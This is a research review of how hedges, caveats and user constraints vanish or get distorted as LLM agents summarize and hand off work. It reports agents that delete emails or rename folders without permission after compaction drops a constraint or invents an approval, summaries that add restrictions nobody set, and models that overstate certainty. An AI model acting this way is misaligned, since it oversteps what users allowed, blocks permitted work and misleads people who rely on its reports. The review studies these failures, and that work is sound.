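The value of 4.4 comes from one model, one instruction and one rating scale, so it should not be treated as a property of language models in general. Perez and colleagues found that the positions of attractors varied between models, and that some models lengthened texts while others shortened them. Ghafouri and Ferrara packed 26 elements into a short article and wrote the sweetener texts to cover a wide range of certainty. Such texts are useful for an experiment but unlike most messages between agents, so the results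 may not carry over to those messages.

### The first few handoffs

Few real pipelines pass a message through 100 agents, so the early steps matter most. In the library article, hedges and claims had a half-life of one step, and quotations, percentages and durations had half-lives of three steps or fewer. Names, dates and votes lasted longer. Three or four handoffs are therefore enough to remove much of the support for a claim while keeping the places and sums of money that make the message look specific.

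Other changes take longer, or were not measured early in the chain. The three perspectives on data access faded mainly during the first 20 steps, but the language of frameworks and instructions kept increasing throughout the chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored certainty only at every tenth step, so their data do not show how much the certainty of the sweetener texts had changed after two or three steps. The paraphrase tests suggest that the speed of change varies, since scientific findings changed mostly at the first step and X-ray sentences kept changing.

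Real agents also have different jobs. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses a more realistic design for fiction, in which separate participants plan, write, review and revise a story. A person can take any one of these roles. A similar chain for factual reports could show whether a reviewer restores caveats that a writer removed.

Repeating one instruction may make later steps look safer than they would be in practice, because once a message contains only what the model treats as important, the same instruction is unlikely to remove much more. A new instruction can cause further loss. In another experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara, a judge model still identified anxiety as the main emotion in 96% of anxious social media posts after 100 steps. A rewrite for a human reader then lowered the figure to 27%, and most of the other posts now sounded hopeful. New instructions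 do not always have this effect, since the same rewrite removed none of the library article's remaining facts. But if each agent in a pipeline prioritizes different information, every handoff could cause the kind of loss that occurred mainly at the start of these chains.

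## Why caveats vanish: shorter text or training that favors assertive answers

A model might drop a caveat for at least five reasons. The new text may have to be short, and a hedge is easy to cut. The model may have learned to state results flatly from the text it was first trained on, as news stories often do. Post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, may have rewarded decisive answers. The model may have been told to include only "the important parts". Or the wording may reflect the model's own higher confidence in the claim instead of the source's.

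These explanations make different predictions. If length is the cause, a rewrite as long as its source should keep the source's hedges. If learned conventions are the cause, the effect should vary by genre and already be present before post-training. If post-training is responsible, a model should drop more hedges after it than before. If the instruction is the cause, a request for caveats should bring them back. If the cause is the model's own estimate of whether a claim is true, its rewrites should strengthen claims it rates as likely and weaken those it rates as unlikely.

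### Length explains part of it

In the rewriting experiments by Belem and colleagues, shorter outputs were more likely to sound surer than their sources. But news rewriting still increased certainty more than paraphrasing did after a regression controlled for the change in length, the similarity in meaning and the model. Even among outputs within one word of their source's length, about 45% to 55% of the news rewrites by several models sounded surer.

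Changing "may lower" to "lowers" removes one word, so the one-word margin is less strict than it looks. Still, a model that cut only one word was probably not short of space.

Neither test set a word limit. The instructions asked for one sentence, and the models chose its length. A model with a decisive style would use fewer hedges and therefore write shorter sentences, so the short sentences could be a result of the style rather than the reason hedges were lost. Length may also matter more in compaction, where a summary is often a small fraction of the original, than in a test on single sentences.

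Pressure to be brief can also come from training. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an agent's history with this reward:

reward = reconstruction quality − λ × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

Reconstruction quality measures how well hidden blocks of the history can be recovered from the summary, and λ sets how heavily the reward penalizes length. Without this penalty, a summary that copied most of the history would score well. Under this reward, including a "may" helps only if the model that judges the reconstruction lowers the score when the word is missing. A summarizer trained this way could keep dropping hedges even when a user allows a long summary.

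### Belief explains little

To test whether models strengthen claims because they believe them, Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported or opposed each research finding and how certain they were. The researchers combined the answers into one score and compared it with the change in certainty when the model rewrote the finding. The correlation was about −0.1, but it should have been clearly positive if models strengthened the claims they believed.

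X-ray sentences provide further evidence against this explanation. A model has no prior opinion about whether a particular patient has fluid around the lungs, yet most models strengthened such sentences more often than they weakened them. The belief test is limited, though, because a model's answer when asked about a claim may differ from whatever influences its choice of words. The findings also came from published papers, so the models probably strongly rejected few of them, and a narrow range of beliefs makes a correlation harder to detect.

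### Conventions fit the differences between genres

Science journalism favors confident language, while radiologists have standard ways to express degrees of doubt. A model that had learned both conventions would strengthen claims most when rewriting findings as news and least when rewriting X-ray reports, which is roughly what happened after one rewrite. The conventions make it harder to explain why X-ray sentences kept losing their hedges over five paraphrases, since a model that followed radiology's conventions should have preserved them.

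If the models had simply imitated journalists, their rates of change would also have been closer to those of journalists. But a model may have learned the most typical phrasing and used it everywhere, while journalists vary theirs.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared advice that people and models gave to quiz-takers. People used hedging words about 40% more often, and the models used more words of complete certainty. Since the models learned to write from human text, post-training may have made them more assertive, or the text they were trained on may be more assertive than the way people talk when they give advice.

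The convention of writing impersonally can remove caveats even when a model has no preference for certainty. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when asked for minimal edits to an essay, while human editors typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. If a model rewrites "we suspect that the drug works" as an impersonal statement, it can drop the hedge and the attribution along with the "we".

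### Reward models penalize doubt

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

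Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied when in training models become overconfident. They compared versions of GPT-3 from before and after RLHF, using test questions and prompts that mostly asked for a statement of certainty. The base and fine-tuned versions used more weakeners, such as "I'm not sure", than strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". The versions trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and final versions.

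Zhou and colleagues also used an open reward model from OpenAssistant to score different ways of answering a question about a capital city. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human preference data used to train such models showed a similar but much weaker pattern. People chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. Removing the "may" from "drug X may lower blood pressure" leaves a plain statement, the form that scored highest.

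Newer reward models have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four more recent ones, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

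Reward models can judge quality without the penalty on hedging. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The models then preferred hedged answers on questions where they could not identify the right answer, and still preferred direct answers where they could.

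Some developers deliberately penalize hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains image-captioning models and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond a free allowance, so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61% of its original value. The penalty keeps a model from avoiding errors by being vague about everything. The allowance grows with caption length and leaves room for occasional doubt, but the penalty depends on the number of hedges, not on whether each is justified.

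The length and training explanations partly overlap. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized long answers, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Hedging tends to make answers longer, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes in a review of this research, so a penalty on length can also discourage hedging.

All this evidence concerns rewards, and Fein and colleagues did not check how much of the bias a language model learns from them. The tests also did not include hedges that pass on someone else's doubt, such as "a preprint reports that drug X may lower blood pressure." A reward model could accept these even if it penalizes hedges that express the writer's own doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure."

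### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is a more direct test, because the two share their original training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three such pairs on multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence was higher after post-training in every comparison. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

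This increase was not always harmful, since calibration of stated confidence improved in six of the nine combinations of model and test and got worse in three. For example, the base version of Llama had understated its accuracy by 33 points, while the tuned version overstated it by only about 8. Base models are also poor at following instructions, so a base model's figure of 49% may not be a real estimate.

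Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked 22,267 factual questions of five pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose words the model had assigned a probability of at least 95%. After post-training, the count rose from 97 to 1,366 for Mistral-7B, and 10- to 35-fold across the five pairs. Part of the increase came from the chat format that post-trained models normally use. But when three post-trained models were given the same bare prompts as their base versions, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

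This shows that post-training can make a model surer of its answers, but it doesn't show that the model writes with fewer hedges, since a model can assign 99% probability to "may" as the next word. Proskurina and colleagues' work is more relevant because they measured the confidence that models stated, but they asked the models to give a number rather than retell someone else's claim.

In the available comparison of summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generally overgeneralized more than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. They connect this with evidence that older models more often avoided difficult questions, while newer ones gave authoritative but wrong answers. Heavier post-training could explain both trends, but so could differences in size or training data, because the study did not compare the same model before and after post-training.

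### Training that rewards doubt

If rewards can remove doubt, different rewards should be able to restore it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, begin with the usual scoring for problems with checkable answers, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then never scores worse than "I don't know". They instead give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when

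p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 10, when it is more than 91% sure.

On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 in training reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. But the model also declined to answer 34% of the problems, and its share of correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. A mild penalty of λ = 1 gave a better trade-off, reducing wrong answers to 6.25% while the model still got 87.6% right.

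Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models still almost never declined to answer. This supports the idea that training had ingrained the habit of answering. But declining to answer is different from hedging an answer with "may". A summarizing model that learned to abstain might leave out every uncertain claim, so the next agent would receive neither the claim nor its hedge.

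Other methods train models to use hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* samples several answers to each question, measures how well they agree and adds a matching hedge. It then fine-tunes the model on the results. Faithfulness scores range from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to how consistent the model's answers are. OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 when it was only prompted to express uncertainty. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

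*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method for expressing uncertainty. First, reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving each sentence a confidence score that matches the consistency of its answers. Then a second model rewrites the text with suitable hedges. Training on one dataset also improved results on others.

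These results show that post-training can make a model express more or less doubt, but not that ordinary post-training causes summaries to lose caveats. Training could reduce that loss even if something else caused it.

The two hedging methods also train a model to match its hedges to its own confidence, whereas a faithful summary has to match the hedges in its source. If a model always answers that drug X lowers blood pressure, these methods would teach it to state the claim firmly, even when it is summarizing a preprint that says the drug "may" do so. Training for faithful summaries would need a reward that depends on how well each claim matches the text it came from.

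### Why some texts become less certain

A simple preference for assertive language cannot explain why the most assertive texts lost certainty in telephone-game experiments. It also does not explain why Llama 3.3 weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them, or why GPT-6 Astra softened so many claims when asked to prepare papers for peer review.

The scores from Zhou and colleagues are consistent with some of this softening. Their reward model ranked plain statements above strengthened ones, so training with it should remove "certainly" as well as "perhaps", but it should not turn a plain statement into a hedged one. If models have learned a usual level of certainty for each kind of text, that can explain changes in both directions. Post-training might also have taught models a cautious, balanced tone for some subjects. These studies used open reward models, and companies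 may use quite different rewards for their own products.

The instruction probably determines which of these habits has the most influence, but it can't be the whole explanation. Models also changed certainty in plain paraphrases that did not ask for "the important parts", and they still changed many claims when the prompt asked them to preserve certainty.

Length and post-training are therefore both plausible contributors, and learned conventions best explain the differences between genres. The evidence for post-training is the most extensive, but nearly all of it comes from question-answering tests, where the model has to decide how sure it is. When rewriting a text, the model only has to keep the source's level of certainty.

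### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would give the same rewriting task to a model before and after post-training. Each claim would have a hedged version ("drug X may lower blood pressure") and a plain one ("drug X lowers blood pressure"). The model would rewrite both under a tight length limit, such as half the original, and under one loose enough to keep every word. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

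| Explanation | Base and post-trained versions | Tight and loose limits | Hedged and plain sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Similar losses | Hedges disappear mainly under the tight limit | Plain claims stay plain |
| Conventions | The base version already drops hedges | Losses remain under the loose limit | Both move toward the usual wording of the genre |
| Post-training | Losses rise sharply after post-training | Losses remain under the loose limit | Hedged claims become plain, and plain ones stay plain |
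| Instruction | Similar losses if both versions follow it | Losses remain under the loose limit | Asking for caveats restores the hedges |
| Belief | Losses follow what each version believes | Losses remain under the loose limit | Accepted claims lose hedges, and doubted ones gain them |

Testing the last two explanations requires extra conditions. To test the effect of the instruction, half of the prompts should ask for caveats. To test the effect of belief, the set of claims should include familiar true ones, familiar false ones and some about invented drugs, on which the model can have no prior belief.

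Length limits and post-training could also work together. A base model and its post-trained version might both keep their hedges under a loose length limit. Under a tight limit, the base model might cut all kinds of words equally, while the post-trained version cuts hedges first. The tight limit would then be the reason for cutting, and post-training would determine which words are cut. A study that varied only the length limit or only the post-training would miss this interaction.

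Base models need examples because they do not reliably follow instructions. The examples should not teach a model to keep or drop hedges, so they could be rewrites of train timetables or directions. The post-trained version should receive the same prompts both without chat formatting, as in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, and in its usual chat format. The scoring should also count omitted claims, since a model that drops every hedged claim would otherwise seem never to inflate certainty.

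Researchers could identify the training stage at which hedges begin to disappear by comparing already published versions of open models from different points in training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used this method to study how readily models agree with users. It tested four open model families, three of which had a version from after every stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a user's stated opinion on the model's agreement rose from 19 to 42 points at the stage that trains directly on preferred and rejected answers. A result for hedges might not apply to the newest commercial models, because recent top models resisted a leading "right?" at the end of a question and no version of the open models did. This difference suggests that the companies use a training step that the open recipes lack.

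## Experiments on handoffs between agents

A missing caveat does harm only if someone relies on the message. In handoff experiments, a second agent uses the message for a task, such as rating a company or finishing a program, and researchers compare the result with what the agent produces when it has the original material. Models often give different answers to the same input, so a fair comparison also has to measure how much the second agent's answers vary when nothing is missing.

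### Doubt that vanishes in a relay

*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 conference paper, tested a two-agent chain in which a subagent replied to an orchestrator and the orchestrator relayed the reply. The researchers ran three open-weight models on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools, and applied four standard estimators of a model's uncertainty to both agents. The two agents' estimates correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was the same, so the orchestrator's uncertainty when relaying an answer was a poor guide to the subagent's uncertainty about it. The paper calls this effect "vanishing uncertainty".

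A likely reason is that repeating an answer is easier than finding one. Common confidence estimators use the probability a model assigns to its own words, or the agreement among several of its answers. Suppose a subagent guesses that a bridge opened in 1932 but considers 1931 almost as likely. An orchestrator that reads "1932" will repeat it nearly every time, so its confidence score will be high even though the subagent was unsure. A confidence score taken at the end of a chain is therefore a poor way to detect a weak guess at the start. The weak correlation doesn't show that the messages lacked hedges, though, because a hedge is just as easy to copy.

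Evidence in the message may be more useful to the next agent than a score. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents sent the orchestrator their current state (including any uncertainty), a request and supporting evidence from their tools. Removing any one of these lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Each variant ran only twice, so the ranking is tentative.

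### Company reports, in full and in summary

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries change decisions, using 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from large US companies. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the outlook for each company's shares as bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly, sell, hold or buy). They judged both the full text and a bullet-point summary less than 5% as long, written by GPT-5.4-mini. Each decision combined three readings to reduce random variation.

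The table shows how often the decision differed from the one based on the full text, averaged over the two models.

| Material | Full text, read again | Ordinary summary | Summary with an instruction to keep context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 7.0% | 31.5% | 21.2% |
| Earnings calls | 5.7% | 24.9% | 22.1% |

In *Flippin' heck*, the investment writer Joachim Klement (2026) gives higher rates of changed decisions on rereading, about 11% for filings and 9% for calls. These figures are for Gemini alone. When Gemini read summaries, its decisions changed on 33.0% of filings and 23.9% of calls, so the gap remains large. Klement describes the changes as flips between buy and sell, but they also include moves to or from neutral.

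Lee and colleagues traced part of the effect to missing caveats and other context. They split the filings into single facts and labelled each as a headline fact, as context (a caveat, comparison or offsetting result) or as boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. They then added the missing context back to the summaries that had changed a decision, which restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%.

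The choice of summarizing model also mattered. Lee and colleagues compared four models and found that two models' summaries of the same document led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Some models tilted the decisions toward bullish and others toward bearish. Longer summaries helped, but even those with 40 bullet points changed more decisions than rereading did. The instruction to keep context lowered the rate of changed decisions for filings by about ten percentage points without adding bullet points, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. The smaller improvement for earnings calls could be due to chance.

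A changed decision is not necessarily worse, because the model's decision based on the full text could also be wrong. Some evidence of harm comes from a test in a commercial forecasting product, which measured how well predicted share returns correlated with actual returns in the next quarter. The reported figures imply that this correlation was about 13% weaker when the predictions were based on ordinary summaries instead of the full documents.

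### Instructions that compaction drops

Compaction can also remove a user's instructions about how to do the work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call these "side constraints" because removing one changes which actions are acceptable but not the goal. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but told it "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it, and the user sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorize deleting anything.

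The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The constraint survived compaction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the follow-up message, so they are not fully independent.

In a second version, the user repeated the constraint right after compaction, yet the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summary may have changed the task as well as omitting the constraint. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the task went from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, a change in evidence status from proposal to instruction.

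For a broader test, they inserted 15 different constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and research. On average only 17% of the constraints survived compaction. Several conditions affected this rate:

- In one set of agent histories, about 90% survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each constraint had more material to compete with.
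- Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the start.
- Opening with "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 9.1% to 22.0% with one compaction prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another.
- Instructions about how to reach an answer survived least often, while preferences between equally good answers tended to do best.

Without the constraints, the next model followed them only slightly more often than chance. After compaction, models choosing between two options picked the one that followed the constraint about 54% of the time. Adding the constraint after the summary raised the rate to between 94% and 98%.

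Losses were much lower in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 sessions between people and coding agents and found that 81% of 269 user constraints were still in the next summary. A second judge model put the loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, still far below the 83% that Wang and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues made some of their histories by joining separate conversations, so an inserted constraint may have looked irrelevant to a summarizing model. But joining can't explain the whole difference, because no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 naturally occurring constraints they tested in unjoined coding histories. A more likely reason is that the count for the real sessions included feature requirements, which describe what to build. A summary has to include these to describe the task at all, and they were lost least often. The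 summarizing models also differed, and Wang and colleagues mostly tested open-weight ones.

Both studies found that process instructions are especially likely to be lost. In the real sessions, compaction dropped 35.9% of them and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which specify what the agent should leave alone. An average over all constraints hides these losses, because compaction can keep every requirement for a new login page but drop the instruction not to touch the payment code.

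### Permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also add a permission or restriction that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, built office and coding tasks with a ledger of which actions were allowed, forbidden, or subject to approval. After compaction, the agent that continued the work saw the summary and the general system prompt but not the user's original request.

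Among 2,138 summaries by two small open models, unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of those by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. Unsupported approvals appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed each case in two separate readings. It read only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so Chu treats the rates as lower bounds, provided that Claude's judgments are right. In a check of 60 items, a human reader agreed with six of the seven cases Claude had confirmed and found 12 more, which also suggests that the true rates may be higher.

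Many of the false approvals began with a lost qualification. In one task, a man named Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval. The summary kept the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but left out the withdrawal. The successor agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Of 42 false approvals that Chu traced, 18 followed a withdrawal. In 21 others, the agent had treated a remark such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" as permission, though the speaker had no authority to approve anything.

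Chu tested whether the false sentences changed the successor's behavior by restoring each task to the moment of compaction and running the successor four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. The table separates planned tests from later analyses. It shows the number of runs in which the successor asked for confirmation (for restrictions) or took an unauthorized action (for approvals). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if replacing the false sentences had no effect.

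| False statement | Tasks | Status of the test | Original summary | With filler | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | First test set | Planned | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 0.58 |
| Restriction | New versions of the tasks | Planned after the first result | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 0.027 |
| Restriction | Further versions, fixed compaction point | Planned | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | 0.11 |
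| Approval | New versions of the tasks | Planned | 11 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0.063 |
| Approval | New versions pooled with a rerun of the first set | Post hoc | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 0.002 |
| Approval | Further versions, fixed compaction point | Exploratory | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 0.63 |

The evidence on restrictions is weak. The first planned test found no reliable effect, and Chu calls the later positive result fragile. Many of these restrictions arose after the agent asked permission for the wrong target and was refused. Removing the false sentence did not give the successor the right target, so it often still asked for permission.

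The evidence on approvals is stronger but not conclusive. The drop from 24 runs to 7 comes from pooling two sets after the results were known, and the drop was not significant in either set alone. Still, replacing other sentences with the same filler gave a count of 25, and successors with the full history took no unauthorized action in any of the 120 runs. All the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task. Two larger models took no unauthorized actions after reading their own false approvals, but there were only 12 such summaries, and 11 came from a task on which gpt-oss-20b rarely took unauthorized actions either.

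Even a 1.3% rate of false approvals can matter when agents write many summaries. If each summary independently had that chance of containing one, a job with 20 compactions would have a 23% chance of at least one false approval. Successors acted without permission in about a fifth of the runs that began with a false approval. At these rates, 10,000 handoffs would produce roughly 130 false approvals and 26 unauthorized actions. These totals are only illustrative, because Chu designed every task to include a tempting forbidden action, and ordinary work may include fewer of them.

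The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A false restriction usually leads to an unnecessary question, while a false approval can lead to a deleted record or a published draft. False restrictions are more common here, but an overall error rate would count both errors equally.

Chu prevented some of the unsupported restrictions by replacing one sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. In a planned test on new versions of the tasks, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still requested necessary approvals about as often. Chu did not test the new sentence on tasks with unwritten requirements, where it could discourage useful questions.

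### The work that a completion rate leaves out

The simplest way to judge a handoff is to check whether the next agent finishes the task. This check can miss a poor summary, because the agent can sometimes find the missing information again, which takes extra time and money.

*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Shuyu Liu, 2026) measured the effects of shortening an agent's history in planning tasks with a limit of 24 turns. Dropping old turns to cut the history to a fifth of its size did not significantly change GPT-5.5's completion rate, which went from 80% to 85%, but it raised the average number of retrieval calls from 21.0 to 63.9. Retrieval increased in all six combinations of model and task type, and completion did not change significantly in any of them. Restoring the dropped information removed about half of the extra retrieval, so missing information was a major cause.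 Retrieval did not increase in a second environment, where the agent could observe the relevant state directly.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had coding agents take over unfinished work from other agents. They interrupted a Qwen model on 75 programming tasks at 181 points, such as after its first edit or first test result. Successors then continued from the same files with either no other information, the full log of the earlier work, free-form summary notes, or notes with fixed fields. Each cell in the table below shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of actions and tool results per run.

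| Information with the files | Qwen successor | Gemma successor | Devstral successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4%, 99 | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| Full log | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Summary notes | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| Notes with fixed fields | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

KC and Budathoki mainly compare the files alone with the other three conditions, and conclude that the solved rate greatly understates how much work a handoff saves. The comparison between the log and the notes is more useful for studying lost information. With Qwen as the successor, summary notes lowered the solved rate by only about one percentage point compared with the log, but the median run had 29% more steps. With Devstral, summary notes led to 68% more steps and a solved rate 5.6 points lower. However, the median opening prompt was 87,000 characters with the log, compared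 with about 10,000 with either kind of notes.

The overall solved rate includes 61 handoffs, out of 181, where the program already worked and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 handoffs where the successor mainly had to finish the work, successors with only the files solved 14% to 24% of tasks, depending on the model, and those with the most helpful kind of information solved 24% to 28%. The prompts told successors to treat the handoff as historical evidence and to verify it. An agent without that instruction might check less, which would save steps when the notes are right and cause mistakes when they are wrong.

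Compaction can also improve results. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points. Another model seemed to benefit mostly where the full history no longer fit in its context window. But runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls, and some of the weaker agents fell into long repetitive loops more often.

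In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) studied short notes passed through eight agents and found that completion rates can miss a loss of partial progress in models that rarely finish a task under any condition.

Completion rates can also rise along with violations. In an exploratory test, Chu added the true permissions to summaries that contained unsupported restrictions. Successors then completed the task in 102 of 148 runs, up from 32, but the number of runs that broke a rule rose from 8 to 16. Counting only finished tasks would have shown a large improvement and missed the extra violations. The inbox experiment has the same problem, because an agent can clean the inbox by deleting spam without permission.

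## What the records of running agents show

A trace is the log of an agent's run, with its model calls, tool results, messages and summaries in order. In trace analysis, an analyst starts from a failure and reads back through the trace to find the message that caused it. Experiments on handoffs instead change a message and measure the effect.

### Following a failure back to a message

A long run can contain many errors, and an early one may have caused the rest, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends recording the first error that materially reduced the chance of success. The analyst imagines the step with the error done correctly, with everything before it unchanged, and asks whether the failure could still have happened in the same way. If it couldn't, the step is a plausible cause.

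Suppose a user relies on the answer "Drug X lowers blood pressure", and a larger trial then finds no effect. The trace would show that the first handoff dropped the interval and the third dropped the "may", but not what the last agent would have written if it had seen the interval. To find out, someone would have to restore the missing text and rerun the agent several times.

Traces can show that a type of error occurs and at which step, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur with other tasks or models. Reading only failed runs is also misleading, because successful runs contain errors too. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyzed debates, in which several agents answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Errors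 in using tools or evidence were about as common in failed debates (38%) as in successful ones (39%). Persistent wrong framing of the question was more closely associated with failure, appearing in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

Automatic methods are poor at identifying which agent and step caused a failure. Jarmak reports that, on one set of annotated multi-agent failures, such a method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. A later method identified the step 36.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to have people check the labels.

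### Summaries that contain plans

Compaction summaries are a good place to look for guesses that pass as findings. Min and Chen surveyed 29 compaction instructions and found 18 that call for the decisions made and 17 that call for the remaining work. Half of the 18 don't call for the reasons behind the decisions, so a model can follow the instruction exactly and still leave out how weak the basis for a decision was. The survey does not cover Claude Code, whose instruction Anthropic has not published.

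Min and Chen studied the summaries by running GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The agent used the compaction method of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent system, and produced 667 summaries. A judge model checked whether each entry contained information from a tool result or from the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
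|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All sections | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The order of the sections is more reliable than the percentages. OpenClaw automatically copies the user's request to the top of the last section, and Min and Chen do not count the request as a source because the agent can still read it elsewhere. Copies of the request could make up nearly half of that section's entries.

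The judge was also too strict. In a sample of 300 decisions and open tasks, it recognized only 64.2% of the entries that had a source, although 96.9% of the entries it credited with a source did have one. The sample therefore contained about three entries with a source for every two that the judge credited. If that ratio held for all decisions and open tasks, the share without a source would fall from 38.7% to well under 20%.

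In the same sample, 90.6% of entries without a source were correct, compared with 92.2% of entries with one. Min and Chen went on to build a filter that removes entries without a source, so it also removes many correct ones.

Only 20.5% of the decisions and open tasks without a source reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Each summary nevertheless contained about four such entries, because the model kept writing new ones. A heavily reworded entry counts as new, so some may have survived in other words. In telephone-game experiments the damage mostly accumulates as a message is passed along, but here the model could make new guesses at every compaction. Checking one summary would therefore do little to protect the next.

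### The movie list

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine of these because the reference solution for their tasks compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. In 29 of the other 35, the agent failed while carrying out a specific summary entry. Tool results supported only four of these entries and contradicted three. The other 22 had no support.

In one failure, the agent sent a movie list to a friend, here called Leslie. The analyst works backward from the failed check to the action responsible, a text message containing every title in a note. This action matches an open task in the summary: "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message." No tool result contains that task. The summarizing model wrote it by rewording the user's request, and left out the condition "as per their request".

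Compaction in this setup keeps the user's instruction unchanged, so the agent could still read the original request, but it followed the version in the summary. Keeping the source available is therefore not enough to ensure that an agent follows it when the context also contains a more specific paraphrase.

Fifteen of the 29 failures involved a reworded condition of this kind. Five involved an invented instruction to report something, and three involved a statement that the tool results contradicted, such as a wrong total for payments to a roommate. In the remaining six, the summary carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete.

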